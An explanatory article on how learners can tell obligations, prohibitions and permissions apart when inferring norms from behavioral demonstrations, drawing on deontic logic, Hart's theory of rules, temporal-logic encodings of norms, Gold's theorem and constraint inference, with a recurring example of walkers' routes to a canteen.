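# Telling obligations, prohibitions and permissions apart in behavioral demonstrations

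## What does a demonstration leave unsaid about the rules behind it?

Learning from demonstration means working out a task or a rule from examples of someone carrying it out. Roboticists use it to teach machines skills that are hard to write down, researchers on multi-agent systems use it to find the rules of a group that a newcomer has joined, and children learn this way all the time. A demonstration records a sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them. It does not show whether the person had to take those actions, or whether the actions left out were forbidden, unpleasant, out of reach or perfectly acceptable. Philosophers call an action's status under a set of rules (obligatory, forbidden or permitted) its deontic modality.

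Take a building with a canteen. Three routes lead there from the entrance: a corridor, a courtyard and a laboratory. An observer watches ten people walk to lunch. Six take the corridor, four take the courtyard, and nobody crosses the laboratory. At least six explanations fit:

- A rule forbids crossing the laboratory.
- The walkers dislike the laboratory, perhaps because it smells.
- They cannot cross it, because the far door is locked.
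- The idea of crossing it never occurred to them.
- Anyone may cross it, and by chance none of the ten did.
- Rules require the routes that people took: staff must use the corridor, say, and visitors the courtyard.

Longer observation makes chance a less likely explanation for why nobody crosses the laboratory. If each walker picked one of the three routes at random, the probability that none of ten walkers would cross it is about 1.7 percent (two thirds to the tenth power). If each walker had a one-in-ten chance of crossing, that probability would be about 35 percent for ten walkers but close to zero for a hundred. Longer observation doesn't help distinguish a ban that everyone obeys from a strong dislike or a locked door, because all three produce no crossings however long the observer stays.

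Several of the explanations can also be true at once. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), pointed out that some laws prohibit things many people would never think of doing. He asked what it means to say that a person obeys an order when they would have done the same thing without it. The psychology paper *A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms* gives the example of a group whose members put their trash in bins. An onlooker may conclude that they are complying with a norm, that they want a clean environment, or both.

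### A model of the walk

To compare the explanations, a learner needs a model of the choice each walker faced, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. In a model of a demonstrator, the reward is a number for how much that person wants a state or an action.

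Suppose reaching the canteen earns 10 points and each step loses 1. The corridor and the courtyard take four steps each, and the laboratory takes two. A walker who minds the smell loses another 5 points by crossing the laboratory. That walker would get 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 from crossing it and 10 − 4 = 6 from either of the other routes, and so stays out. A walker who does not mind the smell would get 10 − 2 = 8 from crossing. If that walker also stays out, something other than this reward is responsible.

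In the model, a locked door removes crossing from the available actions, and dislike lowers the reward. None of the model's four parts is specifically for rules. A modeler can represent a rule as a missing action or a very large penalty, but the model then no longer distinguishes a ban from a locked door or a strong dislike. This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, a common family of methods. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes the method as starting from a known optimal policy (a choice of action for every state) and looking for the reward that would yield it. With the other numbers above held fixed, any penalty greater than 2 on the laboratory accounts for all ten walks, so penalties of 3 and 300 fit equally well.

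Alcaraz also describes a labelled MDP, which attaches to each state the simple facts that are true in it. These facts, listed in order for one demonstration, form its trace. A trace of someone who took the corridor runs, with repeated steps merged: entrance, corridor, canteen. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about a single trace, and three of its operators come up constantly in work on learned rules:

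- G means "always". G(not laboratory) is true of a trace in which the walker is never in the laboratory.
- F means "eventually". F(canteen) is true of a trace in which the walker reaches the canteen at some step.
- X means "next". X(corridor), read at the entrance, is true if the walker's next step is into the corridor.

The formulas G(not laboratory) and F(canteen) hold of all ten traces, whichever of the six explanations is right. They describe how the walks went, but don't establish that the walks had to go that way. A formula about one trace also cannot directly express that a walker was free to do otherwise.

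### Obligatory, forbidden, permitted

A norm is a rule shared by a group that makes an action or outcome obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a given context. The context is part of the norm, since the rule for crossing a laboratory at noon may differ from the rule for crossing it during a fire. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) describes a robot named Pepper that learns norms for different kinds of scene. Each norm consists of an operator (obligatory, forbidden or permissible), a context, the action or state the operator applies to, and an interval between 0 and 1 that expresses the robot's uncertainty.

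Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies how these notions relate. Write O(p) for "p is obligatory" and P(p) for "p is permitted". On the traditional scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, obligation is enough to define the rest:

- p is forbidden when O(not p): one is obliged not to do it.
- P(p) holds when O(not p) does not: p is permitted when it is not forbidden.
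- p is optional when neither O(p) nor O(not p) holds.

If obligations never conflict, every action is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden, and every obligatory action is also permitted. Someone who had to take the corridor and also had to avoid it would break this scheme, because taking it would be both obligatory and forbidden. Philosophers dispute whether such conflicts can arise. Whether or not they can, a permitted action is not always obligatory, since a person may be allowed to take the courtyard without having to.

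The same rule can often be worded as either an obligation or a prohibition, because the two are forms of one notion. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright wrote in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action*, that what one ought to do is what one must not leave undone. Suppose three routes lead to the canteen, through the corridor, the courtyard or the laboratory. Anyone who walks there by one of these routes either obeys both "walk to the canteen by the corridor or the courtyard" and "do not cross the laboratory" or breaks both. Somebody who stays at the entrance obeys the prohibition but not the obligation. Computer scientists keep both wordings mostly for convenience. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) treats prohibitions as bans on certain effects at all times ("Don't empty the apple orchard") and obligations as goals to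 pursue over a stretch of time ("Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps"), but notes that each could be written as the other.

Two further inferences look natural but are invalid because people break rules: inferring that p happens from "p is obligatory", and inferring that p was permitted from "p happened". The ten walks therefore do not even establish that people are permitted to use the courtyard. To infer the rules from demonstrations, an observer has to add an assumption, usually that the data are compliant, meaning that no demonstration breaks a norm.

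If a compliant person does something, it was not forbidden, so it was either obligatory or optional. If a compliant person could have done something and did not, it was not obligatory, so it was either forbidden or optional. Suppose the ten walkers all comply with the same norms. Six took the corridor and four did not, so the corridor was neither forbidden nor obligatory, which means it was optional. The same reasoning shows that the courtyard was optional. Nobody crossed the laboratory, so crossing it was not obligatory, but it could have been either forbidden or optional. The routes could still have been required if different norms apply to different people, such as staff and visitors, or if the requirement was to take one of the two routes, which for these walkers amounts to a ban on the laboratory.

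Even an "optional" act can be permitted in a weak or a strong sense. It is weakly permitted when no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted when a norm allows it, either because the authority considered the act and decided to permit it or because the permission follows from its other norms. Von Wright noticed that nobody can list all possible acts because new ones keep appearing. For example, nobody could get drunk before someone found out how to distil alcohol. Any authority therefore leaves many acts unconsidered, and these are weakly permitted by default. A sign reading "Staff may cross the laboratory" creates a strong permission. A rulebook that never mentions the laboratory leaves at most a weak one, and whether a newcomer should rely on it depends on what the group assumes about things its rules do not cover.

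Someone who finds a laboratory locked learns nothing about whether a rule allows or forbids walking through it. Von Wright adopted the principle that "may" entails "can", as "ought" does, so a norm can only concern things its subject is able to do. But he meant ability in a general sense. A person who knows how to walk through laboratories still has that ability when this one is locked, so there can still be a rule about crossing it.

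### Habits and rules

So far "norm" has meant a rule that a group shares, but a group can also behave alike without any rule. Hart's account of the difference is still the standard starting point. He compared a group that goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group in which men bare their heads on entering a church. Both behaviors are general, though not invariable. A habit requires only that people in fact act alike. Where there is a rule, people treat deviations as "lapses or faults open to criticism" and put pressure on anyone who threatens to deviate. They also see the deviation as a good reason for the criticism, and most of those criticized agree. At least some members must see the behavior as a standard for the whole group. Hart called this the internal aspect of rules and contrasted it with the regular behavior that an outside observer could record.

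An ordinary demonstration is such a record. *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (Kaplan, 2021) states the theory for prohibitions: a rule against an action exists in a group if enough members regularly refrain from it and enough of them treat refraining as a standard for judging what people do. The ten walks are evidence that people refrain, but they give no evidence about whether anyone treats refraining as a standard. In Kaplan's example, most people cross a street by walking rather than skipping, and most cross at a crosswalk. Someone who skips across is merely unusual, while someone who crosses elsewhere may strike onlookers as doing something forbidden. Footage of the road would show the same kind of regularity in both cases.

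Hart's view has a well-known difficulty, which Kaplan traces to the philosopher G. J. Warnock. When a weak batter comes up in baseball, the fielders usually move closer to home plate, and players and fans criticize a fielder who does not. Hart's conditions seem to be met, yet no rule of baseball requires the move. Matthew Kramer and Leslie Green, who defend Hart, reply that there is a rule, but an unwritten one that looks minor beside the official rulebook. Either way, criticism is better evidence of a rule than regularity is, but it isn't proof, because a colleague who scolds someone for walking through the courtyard in a downpour may only think it foolish.

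Infants seem to expect conformity to bring approval from very early in life. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, which widen in surprise. The infants showed surprise when a group disapproved of and excluded someone who had acted like everyone else, and when it approved of and included someone who had acted differently. Such an expectation is part of what Hart's account requires of a rule, but the result doesn't show whether infants distinguish a rule from a mere custom.

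### When the learner has to act

An observer who only wants to predict what the eleventh walker will do can ignore most of this. As long as the building and the people stay the same, "Nobody crosses the laboratory" will be a good prediction under any of the explanations except chance. A learner that has to choose its own route also needs to consider which explanation is right.

Suppose a robot carries trays to the canteen and has learned a penalty of 5 for entering the laboratory. Building work then lengthens the corridor and courtyard routes to eight steps each. Each is now worth 10 − 8 = 2, while crossing the laboratory is still worth 3, so the robot crosses it. The walkers it learned from would do the same if they had avoided the laboratory only because they disliked the smell. But if they were obeying a ban, the robot has broken it, and nothing in the ten demonstrations indicated that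 there was one.

A robot that treats every gap in the record as a ban makes the opposite mistake. It stops at the entrance when both familiar routes are closed, even though it is allowed to go through the laboratory. A real prohibition can also lead a learner to infer false ones. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) tested a learning algorithm on norms that required or forbade travelling agents to enter particular places, and found that it inferred false prohibitions when real ones made some states unreachable. If the laboratory were instead off limits and were the only way into a storeroom, nobody would be seen in the storeroom either, and a learner might conclude that a second rule forbids entering it.

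In the same experiments, the algorithm inferred many false obligations when it had only a few runs to learn from, because it took customs for duties. If the first three walkers all happen to use the corridor, the corridor looks compulsory, and the first person to use the courtyard seems to be breaking a rule. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reviews evidence that children and adults also confuse what is common with what is required. Children between 4 and 13 who had heard that a group commonly listens to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another, and some explained that it was not allowed. Adults in 30 European countries tended to rate questionable behaviors, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable the more frequent they thought them. The European finding is only a correlation, and people may also overestimate how common a behavior is because they approve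 of it.

One solution is to give the learner examples already labeled with their deontic status. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) describes a robot that keeps a database of actions an instructor has allowed or forbidden on particular objects, and generalizes from those entries to norms. The robot can learn, for example, that it may handle any of Blake's possessions except his favorite pencil. An entry marked "forbid" for the laboratory would settle what the ten walks could not, at least in the ordinary case. But Hart observed in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a later chapter of his book, that even a rule stated in general terms can leave doubt about what it requires in a particular case. For example, a rule against crossing the laboratory may leave doubt about whether it applies to a technician who works there and leaves for lunch by the far door.

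## How are obligations, prohibitions and permissions written in learned rules?

A learner can only infer rules that its notation can express, so the notation determines whether the learner can distinguish an obligation from a prohibition or record a permission. Many notations build on linear temporal logic (LTL), whose operators G ("always"), F ("eventually") and X ("next") describe a single trace.

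### Six forms of norm

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) uses a small language based on LTL to express norms. Agents are modeled as moving through a graph whose nodes are situations and whose edges are actions that lead from one situation to another. A norm restricts the paths agents may take and has one of six forms: three kinds of obligation, each with a matching prohibition. The table applies these forms to the building with three routes from the entrance to the canteen.

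| Form | LTL formula | Rule about the building | When a walk breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually(canteen) | F(canteen) | Everyone must reach the canteen. | At the last step, if the walk never reached the canteen |
| never(laboratory) | not F(laboratory) | Nobody may enter the laboratory. | At every step into the laboratory |
| next(entrance, corridor) | G((entrance and X(true)) → X(corridor)) | Anyone who leaves the entrance must go straight into the corridor. | At the step after the entrance, if it leads elsewhere |
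| not next(entrance, laboratory) | G((entrance and X(true)) → not X(laboratory)) | Nobody may go straight from the entrance into the laboratory. | At the step after the entrance, if it leads into the laboratory |
| eventually(corridor, canteen) | G((corridor and X(true)) → X(F(canteen))) | Anyone who has entered the corridor must go on to the canteen. | At the last step, if no visit to the canteen followed |
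| never(canteen, laboratory) | G((canteen and X(true)) → not X(F(laboratory))) | Nobody may enter the laboratory after visiting the canteen. | At every step into the laboratory after the first visit to the canteen |

The formula "not F(laboratory)" is equivalent to G(not laboratory). X(true) holds whenever the walk has another step, so the four conditional norms require nothing at the end of a walk. Cranefield and colleagues leave out the outer G and explain in words that a conditional norm applies whenever the agent reaches the node it names first.

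The conditional forms can express rules that a flat ban would misstate. For example, someone who enters the laboratory from the corridor through a side door breaks never(laboratory) but not the rule against going there straight from the entrance. The last form in the table might be a hygiene rule that still lets people enter the laboratory if they have not yet eaten.

A walker breaks a "never" prohibition as soon as they enter the wrong room, but can break an "eventually" obligation only at the end of the walk, because until then they may still reach the canteen.

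### Where obligation and prohibition coincide

Suppose the laboratory is walled off, so that the entrance leads only to the corridor and the courtyard. The prohibition "not next(entrance, courtyard)" and the obligation "next(entrance, corridor)" then allow the same walks. Cranefield and colleagues give a similar example, a graph of four nodes in which an agent travels from a to d through either b or c. Forbidding b after a has the same effect as requiring c after a. An agent would also break either norm at the same step, so even the timing of a rebuke would not show which one the group had in mind.

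Other pairs are only partly equivalent. In the same building, never(courtyard) and eventually(corridor) allow the same walks to the canteen. But someone who takes the courtyard breaks the prohibition as soon as they step into it, and breaks the obligation only when they finish the walk without having used the corridor.

The equivalence also depends on the map. If the laboratory reopens, people may walk through it under a ban on the courtyard, but not under a requirement to use the corridor. With three exits, requiring one amounts to forbidding the other two. None of the six forms can express "take the corridor or the courtyard", because each obligation names a single node. A learner using this language would have to record the pattern in the ten walks as a ban on the laboratory, even if the group thinks of it as a choice between two approved routes.

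Norms can also overlap without being identical. For example, anyone who obeys never(laboratory) also obeys "not next(entrance, laboratory)". Cranefield and colleagues therefore tested how well the plans allowed by their learner's inferred norms matched the plans allowed by the real norms, rather than whether the learner recovered the exact norms.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, call the distinction between prohibitions and obligations "not fundamental", but they structure the two differently. Their simulated agents gather apples beside a river that gradually becomes polluted. A prohibition consists of a set of actions and a result that those actions must not bring about. For example, an agent may not move to a cell that contains apples and lies in someone else's territory.

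An obligation has three parts: a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when a cleaner agent finds the river more than 30 percent polluted, it must clean the river within 20 steps. LTL can express a deadline as a list of alternatives. "Clean within three steps" becomes X(clean) or X(X(clean)) or X(X(X(clean))), and a deadline of 20 steps needs 20 alternatives.

The split makes planning easier. To check a prohibition, an agent only needs to look at one action and its immediate result, so it can keep gathering apples and subtract a penalty for any action that breaks the rule. When an obligation is triggered, the agent switches to a different kind of planning and looks for a way to reach the obligation's goal. Further obligations wait in a queue. The river rule could also be written as the prohibition "do not let 20 steps pass without cleaning a polluted river", but an agent could then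 no longer check it one step at a time, because whether the rule has been broken depends on the previous 20 steps.

### Why permission has no formula of its own

None of the six forms is a permission, and no seventh LTL form could express one, because an LTL formula is true or false of a single trace and a permission is not.

To express the sign "Staff may cross the laboratory" in LTL, a modeler would have to choose which traces make the formula false. A member of staff who crosses the laboratory uses the permission, and one who takes the corridor doesn't use it but doesn't break it either. No single trace can violate the permission, which is an instance of the general point in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) that "permissions cannot be violated". The formula would therefore have to be true of every trace, and the only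 such formulas are trivial ones, such as "laboratory or not laboratory". These are all equivalent, so permission to cross the laboratory would mean the same as permission to sing in the courtyard.

A guard who turns staff away from the laboratory breaks an obligation not to get in their way, which can be written as an LTL formula. The guard has this obligation because the staff have a right, which Governatori and colleagues describe as a permission for one party that creates an obligation for another. The permission itself concerns what the staff do, so the guard does not break it and the case is not a counterexample.

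One might still try to write the permission as F(laboratory). Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, explains why this is tempting. Just as something is permitted when it is not forbidden, in LTL something eventually happens when it is not always absent. If G expresses obligation, F therefore seems to be the natural choice for permission. He tried it out on an invented privacy act, modeled on Australian law:

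- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it makes up for the illegal collection.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an organization without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information without looking at it. Destroying it makes up for collecting it. But the organization was never permitted to collect personal information, so it was not permitted to collect medical information either. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal. Yet all of his formulas were true in this case. One of them translated the third norm's ban as "if personal information is never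 collected, medical information is never collected". Because the organization did collect personal information, the "if" part is false and the whole statement is true.

Governatori concluded that LTL might not be suitable for modeling norms. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lay in this particular translation, since being permitted to do something and eventually doing it are completely different things. They wrote the exception into the ban and divided all possible traces into three groups:

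- **Fully compliant:** G(order or (not personal and not medical)). At every step there is a court order, or nobody collects either kind of information.
- **Weakly compliant:** someone collects personal information without an order at least once, but destroys it afterwards each time, and nobody collects medical information without an order.
- **Violating:** F(not order and (medical or (personal and not F(destroyed)))). At some step without an order, someone collects medical information, or collects personal information and never destroys it.

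The organization's case is now classified as a violation, as the lawyers said it should be. LTL can therefore separate traces that break the norms from those that comply, even when the norms have exceptions.

Unlike the norms, the formulas contain no permission that other rules can refer to. Under the third norm, whether collecting medical information is legal depends on a permission to collect personal information. To write their formulas, Alechina and colleagues had to work out that only a court order gives this permission, and use the court order instead. If a later law also permitted collecting personal information with the person's consent, the third norm could keep its wording, but the formulas would need consent added as another exception to both bans. Governatori had already raised a similar objection, that one could list all the compliant traces and derive formulas from them, but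 only after people had done the legal reasoning that decides which traces comply.

### Other ways to record a permission

The simplest way to record a permission is to have no rule against the action, which makes it weakly permitted. In a learned set of rules, however, a missing prohibition is ambiguous, because the learner may have seen people cross the laboratory or may have had no information about the laboratory.

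A ban can even be missing because two rules conflict. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If nothing establishes which rule is stronger, neither the ban nor the obligation can be derived in their logic during an emergency. Entering and staying out are then both weakly permitted, although the rules address both.

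A second option is to state the permission as an exception to a ban. In LTL, G(laboratory → staff) bans everyone except staff from the laboratory. But the formula permits staff to enter only by not banning them, so it would be the same whether an authority had decided to let them in or had never extended the ban to them.

In defeasible logic, rules hold unless something overrides them, and exceptions are written as separate rules. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a version with three types of rule. Strict rules have no exceptions, defeasible rules typically hold, and defeaters can block another rule's conclusion but cannot establish one. Governatori and colleagues argue that a defeater is a good way to express a strong permission. For example, one rule forbids private car use on weekends when air pollution is high, and a defeater blocks the ban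 in an emergency.

An ordinary obligation would not have the same effect as a defeater. Suppose one rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights and another applies where a sign permits them. If the second rule is an obligation that overrides the first, drivers who see the sign have to turn around. If it is a defeater, the ban stops applying and drivers can choose. Governatori and colleagues also point out that an explicit permission can matter before any ban exists, because it can prevent a later one from applying.

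The remaining option is to treat a permission as a claim about a whole set of traces. *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, by Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, starts from a branching-time logic, which can describe what happens "on all paths" or "on some path" into the future. It replaces these phrases with "obligatory" and "permitted", each relative to a particular system of norms. Using the courtyard is then permitted if at least one path the system allows goes through it, and avoiding the laboratory is obligatory if every allowed path avoids it.

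An optional action needs two permissions, one to do it and one not to do it. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) calls this pair a liberty. For example, a liberty to use the courtyard requires one allowed path through the courtyard and another that avoids it.

With this approach, it is difficult to decide which traces count as allowed. Suppose people who cross the laboratory can make up for it by paying a fine. If the allowed set includes a walk in which someone crosses and then pays, crossing counts as permitted because at least one allowed path crosses the laboratory. Governatori suspects that the same problem affects any logic that counts an action as permitted when it occurs in at least one state that is more or less legal. One remedy would be to define permission using only the fully compliant traces and to keep the weakly compliant ones in a separate group, as Alechina and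 colleagues do.

### Notations with explicit operators

Cranefield and colleagues note that they could have used explicit operators for obligation and prohibition, but their six forms were enough for their purpose. Other notations attach such an operator to every rule.

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, the Pepper robot's norms also have an interval that expresses uncertainty. The interval comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which can leave some of the weight of evidence unassigned to either side of a question. The lower number is the weight of evidence for the norm, the upper number is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it, and the gap between them is the unassigned weight. For the claim "talking quietly is permissible here", [1, 1] means that all the evidence is in favor, [0, 0] that it is all against, and [0, 1] that there is no evidence either way.

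Pepper gathered evidence by asking an experimenter yes-or-no questions. In the first library, the experimenter said that talking quietly was not permissible, and Pepper recorded [0, 0]. In a second library, the experimenter said it was permissible, and the interval became [0, 0.5], which puts half the weight against the permission and leaves the other half open. The lower number stayed at 0 despite the yes, so the interval isn't a tally of answers. The entry for being quiet in a library, [0.5, 1], also reflects two conflicting answers. The order in which Pepper heard them probably explains the difference.

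A plain LTL formula can be true or false of a trace, but it doesn't record how confident the learner is. Pepper's table also shows where the robot has no evidence. It covers six actions in five types of place, and 6 of the 30 entries are blank because Pepper never asked about them, for example about listening in a library. In a list of LTL bans, an action nobody asked about would look the same as one the experimenter had permitted.

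The notation has operators for all three statuses, but Pepper asked only about permission. A "no" answer directly implies a prohibition, while an obligation can only be inferred by elimination. For example, where neither loud nor quiet talk is permitted, Pepper must be silent, but it would need another reasoning step to conclude this from its table.

Alcaraz uses defeasible norms with conditions. One of his examples forbids a vehicle to stop if it is on a road: Forbidden(stop | on road). In his notation, a norm can be inactive because its condition is not met, or active but defeated because an exception applies. Failing to comply with a norm is a violation only if the norm is active and not defeated. In the example, models of two interested parties, a taxi company and the police, contribute exceptions:

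- A car that isn't on a road can stop, because the norm is inactive.
- A private car that stops on a road violates the norm.
- A taxi in service may stop on a road to let passengers in or out. The norm is active but defeated, so the taxi fails to comply with it without violating it.
- A taxi that is out of service loses the exception. It also loses the exception on a high-speed road or where there is a parking spot nearby. The ban then applies again.

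An LTL formula can give the same verdicts by requiring that whenever a vehicle stops on a road, it is a taxi in service, with no parking spot nearby, on a road that isn't high-speed. But the formula combines the ban, the exception and the exceptions to the exception into one condition, so it no longer shows that the exception came from the taxi company's model or that the police model limited it. It also doesn't distinguish a taxi that used the exception from a car that never stopped, because it is true in both cases.

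Defeasible norms also differ from LTL rules when information is missing. Alcaraz applies a ban unless an exception follows from what the agent knows. If the agent doesn't know whether a vehicle is a taxi, the ban on stopping applies. In an LTL trace, "taxi" is either true or false at each step, so the modeler has to decide whether the vehicle is a taxi before checking the rule.

### What "always clean" leaves open

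Suppose a learner watches a laboratory bench for a month and infers G(clean), which means that the bench is always clean. The same trace makes this formula true whether the bench is clean because someone has a duty to keep it clean, because a cleaner has that goal, because the researcher is tidy by habit or because dirt doesn't stick to the surface.

If keeping the bench clean is a duty and the bench gets dirty, someone is at fault and may have to put things right. If it is a goal, the cleaner can try again or give up without doing wrong. If it is only a habit, the researcher has only done something unusual. Governatori says norms differ from other kinds of constraint because breaking a norm leads to an illegal state rather than an impossible one. But in LTL, the formula G(clean) becomes false in all three cases.

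Researchers therefore have to specify the normative interpretation themselves. Cranefield and colleagues state that their formulas should be read as obligations and prohibitions, define when each one is violated, and assume that onlookers sometimes punish violations. Another researcher could read the same formulas as a list of the agents' goals.

Oldenburg and Tan separate norms from goals by giving each agent a reward for what it wants and a penalty for breaking norms it believes in. Habits are harder to exclude, because an agent that believes in a norm believes that everyone complies with it at least a certain proportion of the time, and a habit everybody shares would also meet that condition. In Hart's terms, the belief is about how regularly people act in a certain way, not whether they treat the behavior as a standard for judging one another. The penalty brings the model closer to Hart's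 account, but it represents what motivates an agent to comply, not what entitles others to criticize the agent for breaking the norm.

A learner with an explicit operator could write "obligatory: clean" instead of G(clean), but it would still need a reason to choose that label. Pepper relied on the experimenter's answers. Alcaraz's algorithm finds exceptions to norms in behavioral data, but someone has to identify the norms first.

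## Why are prohibitions hard to see when everyone obeys them?

When everyone obeys a prohibition, a learner sees only positive examples, that is, cases the rules allow. Suppose again that six people reach the canteen through the corridor, four reach it through the courtyard, and nobody crosses the laboratory. The LTL formula "true", which holds for every trace and so allows any walk, fits these observations. A formula that allows only the two observed routes fits them equally well. So does a ban on crossing the laboratory, along with many other rules between these extremes.

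A single example of someone walking through the laboratory, labeled "forbidden", would rule out the hypothesis that everything is permitted, but such examples are often hard to get. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, point out that collecting them for medical devices or self-driving cars could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. The survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) calls learning linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas without such examples "inherently ill-posed".

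### What positive examples can establish

E. Mark Gold studied the problem for languages in 1967. He treated a language as a set of strings, so the set of walks that a rule allows is also a language. A learner receives information about an unknown language piece by piece and guesses the language after each piece. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its guesses are all the same and correct.

Gold's abstract, which appears in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, compares two sources of information for learning a language. A "text" presents every string in the language at least once and no others. An "informant" presents strings both inside and outside the language and labels them accordingly. Gold found that learners with an informant can identify any language in the broad class of context-sensitive languages. With only a text, no learner can identify every language even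 in the simpler class of regular languages, which finite automata can recognize.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the reasoning, which carries over to rules. Suppose a building limits how many laps of the courtyard people may walk before lunch. The limit could be one lap, two laps or any higher number, or there could be no limit. Now imagine someone who chooses the demonstrations to mislead the learner. They show walks of at most one lap until the learner guesses that the limit is one, then add walks of two laps until it guesses two, and so on. There are three ways this can go:

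- The learner changes its guess forever. It then fails if there is no limit.
- The learner stops at some number. It then fails if the limit is one higher.
- The learner guesses at some point that there is no limit, and keeps to that guess. It then fails if the limit is the highest number of laps it has seen.

Therefore, no learner can get all of these rules right, whatever its biases or memory. But Johnson stresses that the theorem is about whole classes of languages and how the languages nest inside one another. Any single rule is still learnable, since a learner that always guessed that rule would be right.

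With three routes to the canteen, there are only a few possible combinations of permitted routes. In Gold's setting, a learner could identify the right combination by always guessing the smallest set of routes that includes everything seen so far. This works because every permitted route eventually appears in the examples. Real demonstrations don't guarantee this. If the route through the laboratory is permitted but nobody ever uses it, the learner will keep inferring that it is banned.

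### The strictest short rule

Roy and colleagues find a formula between "anything goes" and "only what was seen" by limiting formula size and looking for the strictest formula within the limit. The formula must be true of every demonstration, and no other such formula within the limit may be stricter. A formula's size is the number of distinct subformulas it contains. For example, G(not laboratory) has size 3 because its subformulas are "laboratory", "not laboratory" and the whole formula. Requiring the strictest formula excludes "true", which allows everything, and a low enough size limit excludes a formula that lists the observed walks.

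With a limit of 3, G(not laboratory) is a valid answer for the ten walks. But if the notation has a symbol for the roof, G(not roof) is also valid, even though no route to the canteen goes over the roof. Neither formula is stricter than the other, and the algorithms return only one of the valid answers.

One of Roy and colleagues' algorithms for LTL starts from "true" and searches for stricter formulas. When it finds a candidate that isn't at least as strict as the current formula, it generates a trace that the current formula allows and the candidate excludes. Later candidates must exclude this trace too. The algorithm therefore makes up its own negative examples, which nobody has judged to be forbidden. Roy and colleagues write that an earlier algorithm based on the same principle could not overcome the difficulties Gold found, but still described the examples concisely.

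The search for the strictest short formula compares formulas only with one another and with the demonstrations, not with what people would have done without a rule. A ban on the roof therefore does as well as a ban on the laboratory.

### When absence is evidence

Suppose that without a ban, a share q of people would do what the ban forbids. If everyone obeys the ban, those people do something else. Assuming they spread over the remaining options in proportion to how popular those already were, each compliant demonstration is 1/(1 − q) times as likely with the ban as without it. For n independent demonstrations, the factor is (1 − q)^(−n).

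If the three routes are equally popular without a ban, q is 1/3, and ten walks that all avoid the laboratory are 1.5^10, or about 58, times as likely with a ban as without one. The probability of a ban also depends on how likely it was before the walks. An observer who initially put it at 1 percent should now put it at about 37 percent.

The factor depends heavily on q:

| Share who would do it without a ban (q) | Factor after 10 demonstrations | Factor after 100 demonstrations | Demonstrations needed for a factor of 58 |
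|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 58 | 4 × 10^17 | 10 |
| 1/10 | 2.9 | 38,000 | 39 |
| 1/100 | 1.1 | 2.7 | About 400 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.01 | 1.1 | About 4,050 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |

Nobody would bring a horse to the canteen even if it were allowed, so an observer can't learn from the group's behavior whether a rule forbids it.

### Finding the most likely constraints

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It starts with an MDP that describes the situation without the unknown constraints. The researchers must already know what each action does and what reward the demonstrators are after. The reward can be a generic one, such as reaching the goal quickly, or one they learned from people's behavior before the constraints applied. The algorithm then works as follows:

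1. It predicts what people would do without further constraints. Each possible path gets a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the total reward of the path and β is a number for how closely people pursue reward. If β is 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best path.
2. It considers candidate constraints, each of which forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature, such as stepping on a green cell.
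3. It rejects any candidate that a demonstration breaks.
4. For each remaining candidate, it adds up the probabilities of the paths the candidate would remove. The total is q. It selects the candidate with the largest q, because that one makes the demonstrations most likely.
5. It adds the selected constraint to the model, predicts people's behavior again and looks for another constraint. It stops when the next one would improve the fit too little.

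Scobee and Sastry point out that if the algorithm could forbid any combination of states and actions, the best choice would always be to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated, which would again allow only what was seen. The algorithm therefore considers one small constraint at a time.

Adding constraints one by one may miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove a limit on the shortfall. Two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75 percent as much probability as the best possible pair, and for larger numbers of constraints the guarantee never falls below about 63 percent.

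The known reward does much of the work. In the earlier model, where each step costs a point, the corridor and the courtyard are worth 6 points each and the laboratory, a shortcut, is worth 8. The same ten walks then support a ban to very different degrees:

- If β is 0, each route has a one-in-three chance, and the factor is 58.
- If β is 1, about 79 percent of walkers would take the laboratory without a ban, and the factor is about 5 million.
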